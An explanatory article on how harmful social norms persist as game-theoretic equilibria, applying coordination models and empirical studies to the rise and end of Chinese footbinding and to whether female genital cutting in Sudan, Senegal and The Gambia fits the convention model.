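# Harmful and inefficient social norms as stable equilibria

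## What makes a social norm stable, and what makes a stable norm harmful?

Social norms are a group's informal rules, such as how to greet an elder, what to wear to a funeral, and whether to let an insult pass. Many help people live together. Others do harm but still last, some for centuries, because each person does best to follow the rule as long as everyone else does.

Around 1970, after a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head, a professional ice hockey player told *Newsweek* that it was foolish to skate without a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". Yet in secret ballots, according to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), players almost always favored a rule requiring everyone to wear helmets. The economist Thomas Schelling used the *Newsweek* story to open *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973), a study of either-or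 choices in which one person's decision changes what the others get.

### Equilibrium, convention and norm

An equilibrium is a pattern of behavior in which no one gains by changing what they do while everyone else carries on as before. The philosopher David Lewis stressed in *Convention* (1969) that an equilibrium need not be best for anyone, and that everyone in it might be better off if several of them had acted differently.

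In a coordination game, each person wants to match what others do, so more than one pattern can be an equilibrium. Drivers, for example, care little whether they keep left or right, provided that oncoming cars do the same. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) examined how people settle on one pattern without talking. Lewis reports that in Schelling's experiments, people who could not communicate did much better than chance by picking whatever option stood out. The option could stand out for reasons other than being good. Once a choice has worked, precedent makes it stand out the next time, which reinforces the pattern.

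Lewis called the result a convention. Everyone conforms to some regularity, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform if the others do. People call conventions arbitrary because another regularity would also have worked. A convention can start from an agreement or from luck. Lewis's account in *Convention* is more than half a century old but arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026).

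Drivers have a selfish reason to keep to the correct side of the road, but other rules require people to give something up, so self-interest works against them. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both act selfishly. Edna Ullmann-Margalit argued in 1977 that such situations generate norms that solve them by using sanctions to make cooperation worthwhile, which leaves everyone better off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) classes her account with those that explain norms by their benefits.

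In *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), Cristina Bicchieri defines social norms by people's beliefs and preferences. A social norm exists when enough people believe that a rule applies to a situation and prefer to follow it on condition that others do. They follow it because they expect others to follow it, and because they believe others think they ought to follow it too and would disapprove if they didn't. Brushing your teeth every morning is a shared habit rather than a social norm, because most people would do it whatever their neighbors did.

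A sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval that backs a norm, from a frown to exclusion or violence. Bicchieri lists sanctions for offenders ranging from gossip to ostracism and dishonor. *Creating and Enforcing Norms* uses the word more broadly, to include guilt and the "automatic" penalty of a car crash. The crash is better treated separately, because it happens whether or not anyone wants it to, whereas disapproval lasts only as long as people are willing to express it.

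The line between conventions and norms is not sharp. Lewis thought that conventions tend to become norms, because people who count on one another to conform will reproach anyone who does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) recounts Margaret Gilbert's objection that this shows only a tendency, and that a group could in principle keep a convention without ever enforcing it. For harmful practices, the tendency matters more than that possibility, because a practice that people first copied for convenience may later be enforced through shame and exclusion.

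### A game with a bad equilibrium

Suppose everyone in a village follows either practice A or practice B, and two people benefit from dealing with each other only if they follow the same one. Two followers of A get 1 each, two followers of B get 2 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing. The first number in each cell of the table is the payoff to the person choosing the row.

| | Other does A | Other does B |
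|---|---|---|
| Does A | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Does B | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

"All B" and "all A" are both equilibria, because a villager who switches alone drops from 2 to 0 in the first and from 1 to 0 in the second. Every villager prefers all B, and may know that the others do too. But when everyone else practices A, nobody has a reason to switch, because each villager can choose only their own practice, not the whole village's.

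If a share p of the others follow B, someone who deals with them at random gets 2p on average from B and 1 − p from A. B is the better choice when 2p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above one third. This share is the tipping point, where the better choice for an individual switches from one behavior to the other. Ye and Zino (2024), in *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*, give the general formula. If matching on the old practice is worth 1 and matching on the new one is worth 1 + α, the tipping point is 1/(2 + α). A larger advantage lowers the tipping point but never to zero. Even if matching on B were worth ten times as much as matching on A, a villager would do better to stay with A until one in eleven of the others had switched.

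If people occasionally revise their choices based on what others around them do, a village that starts with fewer than a third of people on B returns to all A, and a village that starts with more moves to all B. The range of starting shares that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction. In this game, all B has the larger basin, covering two thirds of the range, but a village that starts with no one on B still stays at all A.

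The better practice does not always have the larger basin, either. In one of Lewis's games, players get 3 for matching on the better option and 1 for matching on the worse, but one of the two loses 26 if he tries the better option and his partner does not. He needs to be more than 90 percent sure of his partner before he tries it. If everyone in a village were in his position, the tipping point would be 90 percent. The loss from a failed attempt can therefore matter far more than how good the alternative is, and for a family that risks a daughter's marriage, that loss is very large. Lewis also imagines a millionaire who offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if every one of them sends him ten dollars, but who otherwise keeps whatever arrives, and Lewis would not send the money.

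Because people respond to those they deal with, the village average is also an imperfect guide to what they will do. With the payoffs in the table, someone with five neighbors, three on A and two on B, gets 3 in total from A and 4 from B. This person therefore switches to B even if the rest of the village is on A. A cluster of neighbors can thus start a change or hold out against one.

Tipping has been observed in experiments. Ye and Zino describe a 2018 study in which Damon Centola and colleagues paid 194 people, in ten groups, for agreeing on a name for a face. Once a group had settled on a name, the experimenters added computer players that always used a different one and made up between 15 and 35 percent of the group. When the computer players made up less than 25 percent, very few participants switched. At 25 percent or more, 72 percent adopted the new name. Because the names were equally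 good, a player who simply weighed the odds would have waited for half the group to switch. A quarter was enough, presumably because people judge by their last few encounters and some of them met the new name several times in a row. The minority that can set off a change may therefore be smaller than the tipping point implied by the payoffs. But people lose nothing by giving up a name for a face, and it would be rash to apply the 25 percent figure to practices on which a family's standing depends.

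### When the better pattern needs enforcement

Schelling split bad equilibria into two groups according to what happens after people escape them. In the first, the better pattern sustains itself once people reach it, as all B does in the table. In the second, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, people would return to the bad pattern unless something prevented them.

Hockey is hard to classify because players went without helmets for different reasons. Some feared ridicule, which fades once everyone wears a helmet, so a single joint switch would have been enough for them. Others believed that helmets slowed them down. If they were right, a player gains an edge by going bareheaded even when everyone else wears a helmet, and the league has to keep enforcing its rule indefinitely. Good intentions achieved little in either case. After Green's injury, his teammate Don Awrey announced that he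 would wear a helmet from then on, regardless of what anyone said. Schelling noted that viewers of Boston's Channel 38 knew he did not. A rule also changes how wearing a helmet looks to others. A player who chooses to wear one may seem cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball batter is timid for wearing the helmet the league requires.

Sanctions can trap people in a worse practice even when they gain nothing by doing what others do. Suppose that B is worth 2 to each person and A is worth 1, whatever others choose, so everyone should choose B. Now suppose that followers of A punish anyone who leaves. The punishment takes 3 from a person who leaves alone, and proportionally less as fewer people remain to punish. The first person to switch to B gets 2 − 3 = −1, compared with 1 for staying. Everyone following A is now an equilibrium, and A remains the better choice for each person until two thirds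 of the others have switched. Bicchieri argues more generally that a norm turns another kind of game into a coordination game. Her examples are mostly norms of cooperation and fairness, but her argument doesn't require the rule to be good, and *The Rules We Live By* grants that many norms are not socially beneficial and are hard to remove once established.

Punishing someone for breaking a norm usually leaves the punisher worse off, so we also need to explain why anyone does it. In a model by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes, the norm collapsed unless people also punished those who failed to punish.

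### Inefficient, harmful or merely arbitrary

People who call a norm bad may mean quite different things by it.

People who call a stable norm harmful may mean that it is inefficient, leaving everyone in the group worse off than another norm they could sustain. In Rousseau's classic example, hunters who go their separate ways catch rabbits and eat badly. Together they could catch a stag and eat well, but the stag escapes if even one of them deserts. Each hunter who expects the others to hunt rabbits will do the same. Lewis counted this as a convention, if a poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Seumas Miller's objection that someone who hunts rabbits has no particular wish that others do so too. They disagree about what to call a convention, but on either view a hunter who goes after the stag alone goes hungry.

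A harmful norm does serious damage to some people, whether or not others gain from it. Schelling remarked in a footnote that the people who manage to organize themselves may be racketeers enforcing a code of silence, or bigots organizing a boycott. If the code of silence suits the racketeers, it is not inefficient among them, but it still harms their victims. A norm can also be both harmful and inefficient. Whether footbinding was both depends on who, if anyone, gained from it.

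A norm can be harmful without being inefficient, because it is inefficient only if some alternative would leave nobody worse off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as examples of inefficient norms, and some of them may be. But if men or the majority benefit from such a norm, it is harmful without being inefficient, and we shouldn't expect everyone to welcome its end. Those who lose from it may still comply. Suppose one pattern of behavior gives the first party 2 and the second party 1, another reverses these payoffs, and a mismatch gives both parties nothing. If the group has settled on the first pattern, the second party gets 1 by complying and 0 by refusing. The second party can't do better by acting alone, so we can't infer from its compliance that it approves of the norm.

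Finally, a norm may be arbitrary but harmless. Ye and Zino note that Dutch Protestants wear the wedding ring on the right hand and Dutch Catholics on the left. Neither group is worse off for its custom. Arbitrariness suggests that a norm could have been different, but it isn't a reason to change the norm.

### Why persistence does not prove a purpose

People often defend old customs by arguing that they would not have lasted unless they did some good. Social scientists call the careful version of this argument functionalism, and it is sometimes convincing. George Akerlof, for instance, explained sharecropping by its effect on effort. A tenant who keeps part of the crop has much more reason to work hard than a laborer on a fixed wage.

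The fact that a norm has lasted does not, in general, show that it is good. In the village game, all A and all B are both stable because nobody gains by switching alone. A visitor who learned only that the village had kept to A for three hundred years could not tell whether A was the better practice or the worse. Knowing how A began would not help either, since people may have settled on it because it stood out, or by accident. Even severe harm does not reliably end a norm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Bicchieri's example of corruption, which can bring a society to the edge of collapse without prompting an overhaul. Whether bad norms lose out in the very long run, as people experiment or as groups compete, is a separate, empirical question.

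A norm lasts only if most of its followers have some reason to follow it under current conditions, even if that reason is only what they expect of one another. Four such reasons recur in the best-studied harmful norms. Parents comply because they expect other families to reject a nonconforming child as a marriage partner, which is the usual explanation of footbinding. Men fought duels partly to protect their reputations by showing others their character. Peers punish people who violate the norm. And people often misjudge what their neighbors think. In one survey, every landlord interviewed was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would be.

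## Why did footbinding last for centuries and end within a generation?

Footbinding was the Chinese custom of wrapping a young girl's feet so tightly that they could not grow to their natural shape. Mothers usually began when their daughters were between five and eight, bending the four smaller toes under the sole and tying them down with a long cloth. The most severe form also forced up the arch until it broke. This left a foot about four inches long, which a woman could not walk on without its bindings. The custom lasted for most of a thousand years and then, in many places, disappeared within a generation.

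Nobody knows how many girls footbinding crippled or killed. In *Bound Feet, Young Hands* (2017), the anthropologists Laurel Bossen and Hill Gates estimate that nearly 200 million women had bound feet in the nineteenth century, but admit that this is largely guesswork. The very uncertain claim that perhaps 10 percent of girls died of the treatment comes from a general history of China published in 1992. The evidence on injuries is better. *Economic correlates of footbinding* (Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips 2018) reports that, of 4,151 women with bound feet, 24 percent said their feet had become infected. All of these women had lived to old age, so their answers can't be used to estimate deaths.

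### From the palace to the village

The political scientist Gerry Mackie gave the best-known explanation of why footbinding lasted in *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (1996). He argued that footbinding was a convention of the marriage market. Families bound their daughters' feet because they expected other families to want brides with bound feet for their sons.

In Mackie's account, footbinding began at the imperial court. An emperor who kept several thousand women could not watch them all, and a woman who could barely walk found it harder to run away or meet a lover. Families one rank down, hoping to place daughters in the palace, copied the practice and exaggerated it. As their daughters moved up, their sons took wives from the rank below, whose families copied it in turn. Because a woman needed smaller feet than her rivals, feet kept getting smaller. Mackie compares this to a theater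 in which the front row stands up, so everyone behind has to stand too and sees no better than before.

The evidence for this origin is thin. The first clear record is an eleventh-century poet's praise of a dancer. The story that a favorite of the emperor Li Yu invented the practice in the tenth century comes from a source that scholars cannot otherwise trace. Bossen and Gates warn that no one can say confidently from the records how common footbinding was in any class of townspeople before the late nineteenth century. But Mackie's explanation of why the custom lasted does not depend on how it started. An ordinary man with one wife had little need to hobble her and would have been better off if she were healthy, but he had to find a bride, and his parents had to marry off his sisters.

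Attempts to stop the custom from above failed. The Manchu rulers banned it in 1665, with severe penalties, and again in 1847. Liberal scholars condemned it throughout the nineteenth century, to no apparent effect. In 1865 the missionary Justus Doolittle reported that some Chinese thought footbinding useless but felt obliged to conform so that their daughters could marry properly. A ban that such parents expected others to ignore did not remove this pressure, because their daughters would still need bound feet to marry properly.

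### The marriage game

In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm*, Efferson, Vogt and colleagues model the marriage argument as a simple game. They present the game for genital cutting in Sudan, where their data went against it, but it also fits Mackie's account of footbinding.

Each family has sons and daughters. A practicing family binds its daughters' feet and wants bound wives for its sons, while an abstaining family does not bind and wants unbound wives. Families meet at random, and their children marry only if both families are the same type. A marriage adds b to a family's utility. Binding subtracts c, whether or not the daughter marries, and c is smaller than b.

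If a share x of families bind, a family that binds finds a match with probability x and has an expected payoff of xb − c. A family that doesn't bind finds a match with probability 1 − x and has an expected payoff of (1 − x)b. The two payoffs are equal at the tipping point, x = (b + c)/(2b). Above that point, a family does better to bind. The table gives the payoffs when b is 10 and c is 2.

| Share of families practicing | Payoff from practicing | Payoff from abstaining |
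|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0 |
| 70% | 5 | 3 |
| 60% | 4 | 4 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 0% | −2 | 10 |

Every family gets a payoff of 8 if all of them bind and 10 if none do, but a family that stops alone gets 0. Stopping becomes the better choice only when fewer than 60 percent of families bind, so slightly more than 40 percent would have to stop together before the rest had a reason to follow.

Persuading families that binding is more harmful than they thought is not enough to end the practice if they still value a marriage more than avoiding that harm, but it does make the practice easier to end. If families come to rate the harm at 6 instead of 2, the tipping point rises to 80 percent, and only a fifth of them need to stop together.

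### What the pledges did

In 1874 missionaries founded the first society against footbinding, for their Chinese converts. They borrowed the public pledge from the American campaign against alcohol. Members promised not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Western women started a national society in Shanghai in 1895, aimed at the non-Christian elite, and a Chinese society founded there in 1897 eventually had 300,000 members. The new republic banned footbinding in 1912, and this time the ban worked in many places.

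The second promise mattered because a family that merely stopped binding left its daughter among people who would reject her. Once members had also promised that their sons would not marry women with bound feet, she could marry into any other family in the society. Before the pledges, presumably, hardly any family would have turned down a bride because her feet were bound, so the reformers had to create the abstaining families in the marriage game.

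An extension of the game, which is not part of the published model, illustrates this. Suppose a share r of matches are within a family's own type and the rest are random. The payoff is then (r + (1 − r)x)b − c for practicing and (r + (1 − r)(1 − x))b for abstaining, and the tipping point becomes 1/2 + c/(2b(1 − r)). With the same values of b and c, the tipping point rises from 60 percent to 70 percent when r is 0.5, so 30 percent of families, rather than 40, are enough to start a change. When r is 0.8, the tipping point reaches 100 percent and the practice stops being stable, because abstainers get at least 8, as much as anyone got under universal binding. A single family can't achieve this because it has nobody of its own type to match with, so it takes a society large enough for the members' children to marry one another.

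Reserving sons also protects the families who stop first. With random matching, if 41 percent of families stopped together, the rest would soon follow, but those 41 percent would at first get only 4.1 each, about half of what they had before.

Mackie argued for pledges using a type of diagram that Schelling devised. The horizontal axis shows how many other families have chosen natural feet, and the vertical axis shows the value of each choice to a typical family. The line for binding starts above the line for natural feet and rises, because bound feet are more of an advantage when fewer rivals have them. The line for natural feet rises faster, because each family that chooses natural feet adds possible in-laws. The lines cross at the tipping point, t. At a smaller number, k, families with natural-footed daughters are as well off as everyone was when all families bound their daughters' feet.

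Members of a society with more than k families are therefore better off even while most of the country still binds, and each recruit makes membership more valuable. The society also teaches people about the harm of binding, which lowers the line for binding, raises the line for natural feet, and moves both k and t to the left. Once t falls below the number of families already pledged, the rest of the marriage pool abandons binding too.

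On Mackie's diagram, binding remains the better choice for a single family until t, although he also says that a member's temptation to break the pledge disappears at k. Between k and t, a member would gain by quietly binding a daughter and marrying her to an outsider. Something else has to make members keep the pledge, such as the disgrace of breaking a public promise, which Mackie also mentions.

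His main evidence that the change was sudden comes from Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking. A survey by the sociologist Sidney Gamble put the share of females with bound feet at 99 percent for 1889, 94 percent for 1899 and zero for 1919. These figures must describe successive groups of girls rather than all the women alive in each year, because women with broken arches could not have recovered. The marriage game predicts a long plateau followed by a collapse, but an outside cause, such as cheap factory cloth, would have produced the same pattern if it had reached Tinghsien in those years.

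### Did unbound girls marry worse?

The marriage account holds only if unbound daughters faced a real penalty in marriage, or if families at least believed they did. Many families did believe it. In 2008 an eighty-year-old woman in Shaanxi told Bossen and Gates how her mother bound her feet when she was seven, hit her when she cried, and said that with such big feet she would never find a husband's family.

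The marriage records of such women suggest that the mothers were mostly wrong. *Marriage Mobility and Footbinding in Pre-1949 Rural China* (Brown, Bossen and colleagues, 2012) studied 7,314 rural women and found that in most regions, those with bound feet were not significantly more likely to marry into a wealthier household. Sichuan was an exception, but the difference was small, with 34 percent of women with bound feet marrying up against 30 percent of the others. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips add that for most women, binding made no significant difference to whether they married at all. China had a shortage of brides, so few families could be choosy. In *Unraveling a brutal custom* (Harvard Gazette, 2011), Melissa Brown also doubted that bound feet won husbands through sexual appeal, because men's mothers picked the brides and had no reason to want a sexy daughter-in-law. This is a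 good objection to theories of erotic taste but a weaker one to Mackie's, since a mother may insist on bound feet simply because respectable families do.

Mackie could reply that these women grew up too late. Most were born between 1905 and 1942, and about 43 percent of them never had their feet bound. The penalty for natural feet should be heaviest when nearly everyone binds and shrink as more families stop, until at the tipping point it no longer outweighs the harm of binding. Marriages made during the decline therefore cannot show what would have happened to an unbound girl in 1850.

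Evidence from Taiwan gives more support to the marriage account. *Sweet Unbinding* (Cheng, Fan and Wu, 2021) compares the island's two largest ethnic groups, the Hoklo, who bound their daughters' feet, and the Hakka, who did not. The two groups often intermarried, and Hakka men did not seek brides with bound feet. Where more Hakka lived, fewer Hoklo women had bound feet, as we would expect if Hoklo parents bound their daughters' feet to help them marry. The paper also cites a finding from the 1915 census that Hoklo women who had never had bound feet first married at 20.4 on average, compared with 18.6 for those who had. Poverty might explain part of that gap, if poor families were less likely to bind their daughters' feet and also married them off later.

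Taiwan also fits the simple game less well because the Hakka left feet unbound even in places with large Hoklo populations. In the game, families who regularly intermarry should end up with the same practice.

Mackie's idea of a belief trap may explain how parents could go on fearing a penalty that was small or imaginary. A belief trap is a belief that people cannot correct because testing it would risk too much. His clearest example comes from genital cutting: some groups in Nigeria believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, so no mother wants to test the belief. Similarly, if every girl in a district had bound feet, nobody saw what happened to a girl with unbound feet, and no parents wanted their own daughter to be the test. Reformers tried to break the trap by telling people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet.

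The idea works better for 1850 than for 1930. By 1930, many villagers could see unbound girls getting married all around them. According to Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips, footbinding ended even though women still believed that it led to a better marriage, so their families must have stopped for some reason other than a change of mind about marriage.

### Girls' handwork

Most Chinese families were farmers who needed their daughters' labor, so it is odd that they crippled the girls. After interviewing about 1,800 elderly village women, Bossen and Gates concluded that footbinding lasted because it kept young girls sitting still at tasks that earned money. A woman from Shaanxi remembered that when she got home from the fields on her newly bound feet, her mother sat her down to spin. She spun for neighbors too, who paid her in cash or steamed bread. Bossen told CNN (2017) that the image of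 women with bound feet as idle sexual trophies is "a grave distortion of history".

Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips tested the idea on interviews with more than 7,000 women from inland provinces. In a sample from 11 provinces, girls who did handwork for sale, wages or barter were 1.24 times as likely to have had bound feet as girls who did not. In a separate sample from Sichuan, they were 1.05 times as likely. The Sichuan result was more secure. When the researchers re-estimated the 11-province result on 10,000 random resamplings of the data, the range of plausible effects just included zero. In the 11-province sample, having a mother with bound feet was a much stronger predictor than handwork. A custom handed down from mother to daughter would produce this pattern, although a mother with bound feet was also more likely to know how to do the binding.

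Binding may also have led to handwork, since a girl who couldn't work in the fields would spend more time at the spinning wheel. The ages also make it harder to explain binding as a way to keep girls at work. Mothers bound their daughters' feet at about five, but the typical spinner learned to spin at about eleven, so the girls would have to have done some other handwork in the six years between.

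The account does help explain where people bound feet. A gazetteer from Jiangsu province recorded that women had natural feet in the districts where they mostly farmed, and bound feet in the districts where they specialized in handicrafts.

### Exams and rice

In *The Shaping of a Gender Norm*, Fan and Wu (2023; not the Fan and Wu of the Taiwan study) combine marriage with labor and try to explain why footbinding spread. They point to the civil service exams, through which fewer than 10 percent of officials got their posts before the Song dynasty began in 960, and more than half did under the Song. A clever boy from an ordinary family could now rise through the exams, while his sister could rise only by marrying. Grooms' prospects therefore came to vary much more than brides' did, and brides' families competed for promising grooms. In a ballad from Henan, a girl with tiny feet marries a scholar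 and eats meat with her bread, while a girl with large feet marries a blind man and eats bran.

To test this, they used reports that 148 county governments filed in the early 1930s on how common footbinding had been before the government's campaign against it. Footbinding was more common in counties with larger exam quotas, which let more candidates pass. An increase of one standard deviation in the quota, a typical difference between counties, raised the likelihood that footbinding was widespread by 17 percentage points. A similar increase in how well the land suited rice rather than wheat lowered it by 5.7 points. Rice needs about twice as much labor as wheat, and women and children did more of the field work where it grew. Consistent with this, footbinding was nearly universal in the northern wheat provinces and rare in much of the far south.

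The rice result is easier to accept than the exam result. The 17-point estimate uses only the differences in quotas that go back to the closure of old military garrisons, while the plain correlation between quotas and footbinding implies about 3 points. Fan and Wu argue that the plain correlation is too low because the state may have given extra places to poor counties, where fewer families could afford to bind. They may be right, but all the counties are in four provinces, which is weak evidence for a claim about the whole empire.

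Their reports also offer some support for Mackie. Among counties that gave percentages, the average share of women with bound feet was 0.7 percent in the ten that described footbinding as rare and 87 percent in the 34 that described it as common. Averages could hide counties in the middle, but a gap that wide suggests that most counties had either very low or very high rates. Among counties that gave reasons, ten of the eleven with little footbinding mentioned women's farm work. Of the 21 where it was common, 17 mentioned tradition or custom and only seven mentioned beauty or marriage. By then the convention had become a norm backed by disapproval. One of the 21, Yiliang, reported that people found women with natural feet outrageous.

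### What changed around 1900

It is hard to say what ended footbinding in the cities because several possible causes overlapped. Between 1895 and 1912, reformers spread pledges against footbinding, cotton mills opened along the coast, and a revolution brought down the empire.

Mackie argues that modernization in general was not the cause, because family life modernized too late and too slowly. In a survey of Chinese cities, parents had arranged 54 percent of the marriages made between 1900 and 1938, and still arranged 20 percent in the early 1950s, decades after footbinding had disappeared from the cities. Growing wealth should have spread the practice, since Doolittle thought in 1865 that only poverty kept some families from binding. This is a fair reply to the view that customs simply fade as countries develop, but it doesn't address the narrower claim that the mills ended footbinding.

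The evidence suggests that competition from factory thread ended footbinding in the villages. Brown and Satterthwaite-Phillips argue that binding stopped when railroads, better roads and dredged rivers brought in factory thread so cheap that spinning at home no longer paid. In some local markets, raw cotton came to cost more than homespun thread. The role of transport explains why binding survived into the 1930s and 1940s in remote inland places. Official bans seem to have had little effect in the villages. Women who had heard of a ban as girls were no less likely to have had their feet bound, and many families unbound a daughter's feet to avoid a fine and then bound them again.

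The campaigners also reached few villagers directly. Before Mackie's article appeared, Gates told him that the women she interviewed almost never recalled any message against footbinding. He answered that her own work contained evidence that the reforming societies and the example of the elite had influenced the villages indirectly. He may be right, but indirect influence doesn't show that pledges ended footbinding in any particular village.

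The best evidence on the role of women's work comes from Taiwan, then a Japanese colony. Between 1905 and 1920, the share of Taiwan's adult women with bound feet fell from about 68 percent to 11 percent. In the same years, sugarcane spread across the island, and cane needed many more female workers than rice did. Cheng and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of a township's land under cane raised the share of women who unbound their feet by 18.9 percentage points. To check that cane was the cause, they used the routes of railroads that carried only cane.

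But these were grown women removing their bindings, which is painful but possible for many. Colonial government-sponsored campaigns had already discouraged parents from binding young girls before 1905, when the sugar boom had barely begun. The government also banned footbinding in 1915, and according to Taiwan Insight's *The Rise and Fall of Chánzú* (2024), about 63 percent of women with bound feet then had to unbind them. An island-wide ban can't explain why townships with more cane changed more, unless officials enforced it more strictly there. In Taiwan, at least, it seems that persuasion kept girls from being bound, and that work and the law led many of their mothers to unbind their feet.

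The marriage game is consistent with both explanations, because c includes a daughter's earnings. Where girls could earn money by spinning, binding cost a family little. When factory thread made spinning worthless and the family needed her in the fields, the cost rose. With b at 10, raising c from 2 to 6 halves the share of families who must stop together, and if c exceeds 10 the custom collapses without any pledge. This would explain why villages stopped at different dates, and why the change was fast once it came.

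Handwork also affects whether footbinding was inefficient as well as harmful. In the game, the girl's pain is a cost to her family, but her parents made the decision and may have given that pain less weight than she did. Suppose her earnings from handwork were worth more to them than all the costs they cared about, so that c was −2. Parents would then get 12 each if everyone bound and 10 if no one did, so they would have had no reason to want the custom to end, even though it broke their daughters' feet.

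## Does female genital cutting fit the convention model?

In his 1996 article, Mackie explained footbinding and female genital cutting in the same way. He argued that families cut their daughters because they expect other families to want cut brides. Researchers who study footbinding have to rely on old records and the memories of very old women, but genital cutting continues, so they can go to the villages and check whether families behave as the marriage game predicts.

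Some practitioners of female genital cutting nick or remove the clitoris, and others also remove the inner labia. In the most severe form, infibulation, they sew the wound nearly shut, leaving only a small opening for urine and menstrual blood. Cutting has no health benefit. The UN population agency's guide *What is female genital mutilation?* lists severe pain, shock and hemorrhage among the immediate dangers. Infertility and complications in childbirth can follow years later. Efferson and colleagues cite an estimate that a single cohort of 15-year-old girls in six African countries will lose nearly 130,000 years of life in pregnancy and childbirth because of cutting.

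More than 230 million girls and women alive today have undergone female genital cutting in 30 countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia, according to WHO's *Female genital mutilation* (2025). UNICEF's *Over four million girls still at risk of female genital mutilation* (2026), a joint statement by the heads of six UN bodies, estimates that 4.5 million girls are at risk in 2026. The share of girls who undergo cutting has fallen from one in two to one in three, and nearly two thirds of people in the countries where it is common want it to end. The practice looks like the kind of trap Mackie described, since so many people oppose it and so many still follow it, but national figures can mislead because some of the opponents belong to ethnic groups that do not cut their daughters.

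### What the model predicts

In the marriage game, a mixture of cutting and non-cutting families doesn't last, so the rate of cutting in every marriage pool should end up close to zero or close to 100 percent. Whether families cut should therefore vary between communities but hardly within them. Suppose that half the girls in a province have been cut. This fits the model if half of the villages cut every girl and the others cut none. If every village cuts about half of its girls, the model is wrong, unless all the villages happen to be in the middle of a change.

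Development agencies were spending millions of dollars a year on programs based on this model, but according to Efferson and colleagues, nobody had clearly shown that cutting followed the pattern. The researchers looked for it in the Sudanese state of Gezira and published their results in *Science* in 2015.

### Henna on the feet

Surveys usually measure cutting by asking parents, who know that the interviewer probably disapproves. Efferson and colleagues instead checked girls' feet for henna. Families in Gezira typically have a daughter cut by the summer before she starts school at six, and almost always put henna on her feet when they do. Young girls wear henna at no other time, and traces stay on their toenails for several weeks. In June and July 2013, photographers and doctors visited one school in each of 45 communities and photographed the feet of nearly all the girls starting school,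 about 2,300 in total. The doctors, who were there to give the routine medical exam, also asked each girl whether she had been "purified", the local word for cutting, and when.

One community had a rate of 100 percent. The rates in all the others were well above 0 and well below 100 percent, and when the researchers ranked them from lowest to highest, they found no gap between a low group and a high group.

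They also compared three statistical models. One assumed that all 45 communities had the same underlying rate and differed only by chance. Another allowed two types of community, one with a low rate and one with a high rate, as the convention model implies. The third gave every community its own rate. The researchers scored the models with AICc, which rises with poor fit and with the number of parameters, so a lower score is better. The single-rate model scored 434, the two-type model 320 and the separate-rates model 270. Even after the penalty for its 44 parameters, the separate-rates model received more than 99.9 percent of the weight of evidence.

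The two-type model was a strict version of the convention model because it gave every high-rate community exactly the same rate. If communities that had settled on cutting varied between, say, 85 and 100 percent, the two-type model would fit badly even if Mackie was right. The missing gap is therefore better evidence against him than the scores are. Both kinds of evidence could mislead, however, because a girl whose family planned to cut her after she started school would count as uncut. A few such families could make the rate look intermediate in a village where everyone eventually cuts.

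A village with a middling rate might also contain two marriage pools, one that cuts and one that doesn't. To check, the researchers asked 2,458 adults, each from a different household, whether their family would refuse a marriage with another local family because of its cutting practices. In every community some people said yes and some said no. The researchers then extended the marriage game so that families could also choose whether to insist on marrying a family with the same practice, and could sort themselves into separate pools. They found no conditions under which a mixture would be stable. The simple game suggests why. If each pool marries only within itself, a cutting family gets b − c and a non-cutting family gets b, so families gain by moving to the non-cutting pool until nobody is left in the other.

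Another test did not require the researchers to know where one marriage pool ended and the next began. They gave 2,260 adults an implicit association test, which uses rapid judgments to measure attitudes that people might not admit to. The adults matched drawings of cut and uncut girls with recordings of positive and negative words. Scores ran from −2, for people who favored cut girls, to 2, for people who favored uncut girls. If the adults came from pools with opposite norms, their scores should have formed two humps, one on each side of zero. Instead, they formed a single hump with an average of 0.06. People in communities with more cutting tended to favor cut girls more, so the test did measure something real.

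Still, a noisy test can make a distribution with two peaks look as if it has one. Wander and Shell-Duncan (2020), in *Social norm coordination and readiness to change female genital cutting*, doubt that snap judgments can capture how people weigh a decision with serious consequences, good and bad. They also report that the drawings showed cut girls in a fabric girls typically wear after cutting, and uncut girls in a fabric from a program against the practice. Some of the scores may therefore reflect what people thought of the program.

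The Sudan results rule out the simple explanation that a whole village keeps cutting because any family that stopped alone would be worse off. In nearly all of these villages, some families cut and others didn't, often next door to each other. Efferson and colleagues caution that they have not shown marriage is irrelevant, since some families in every community said it mattered. They mention other possible motives, such as a belief that religion demands cutting, a wish to satisfy powerful men who want proof of fidelity, or a feeling that cutting makes a girl feminine. Sonja Vogt, one of the lead researchers, told Müller in *Female genital cutting is largely a family matter* that the families who continue have "important private reasons". She may well be right, but the researchers inferred such reasons from the failure of the convention model and did not measure them.

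### Whose neighbors count?

Wander and Shell-Duncan called the Sudan team's dismissal of the convention model "premature". They argued that a village is the wrong unit of analysis where several ethnic groups live together. They had surveyed 1,220 mothers aged 18 to 40 in Senegal and The Gambia, where 97 percent of Mandinka women said their families traditionally practiced cutting and 96 percent of Wolof women said theirs did not. A village that was half Mandinka and half Wolof would have a cutting rate of about 50 percent even if each group were almost uniform.

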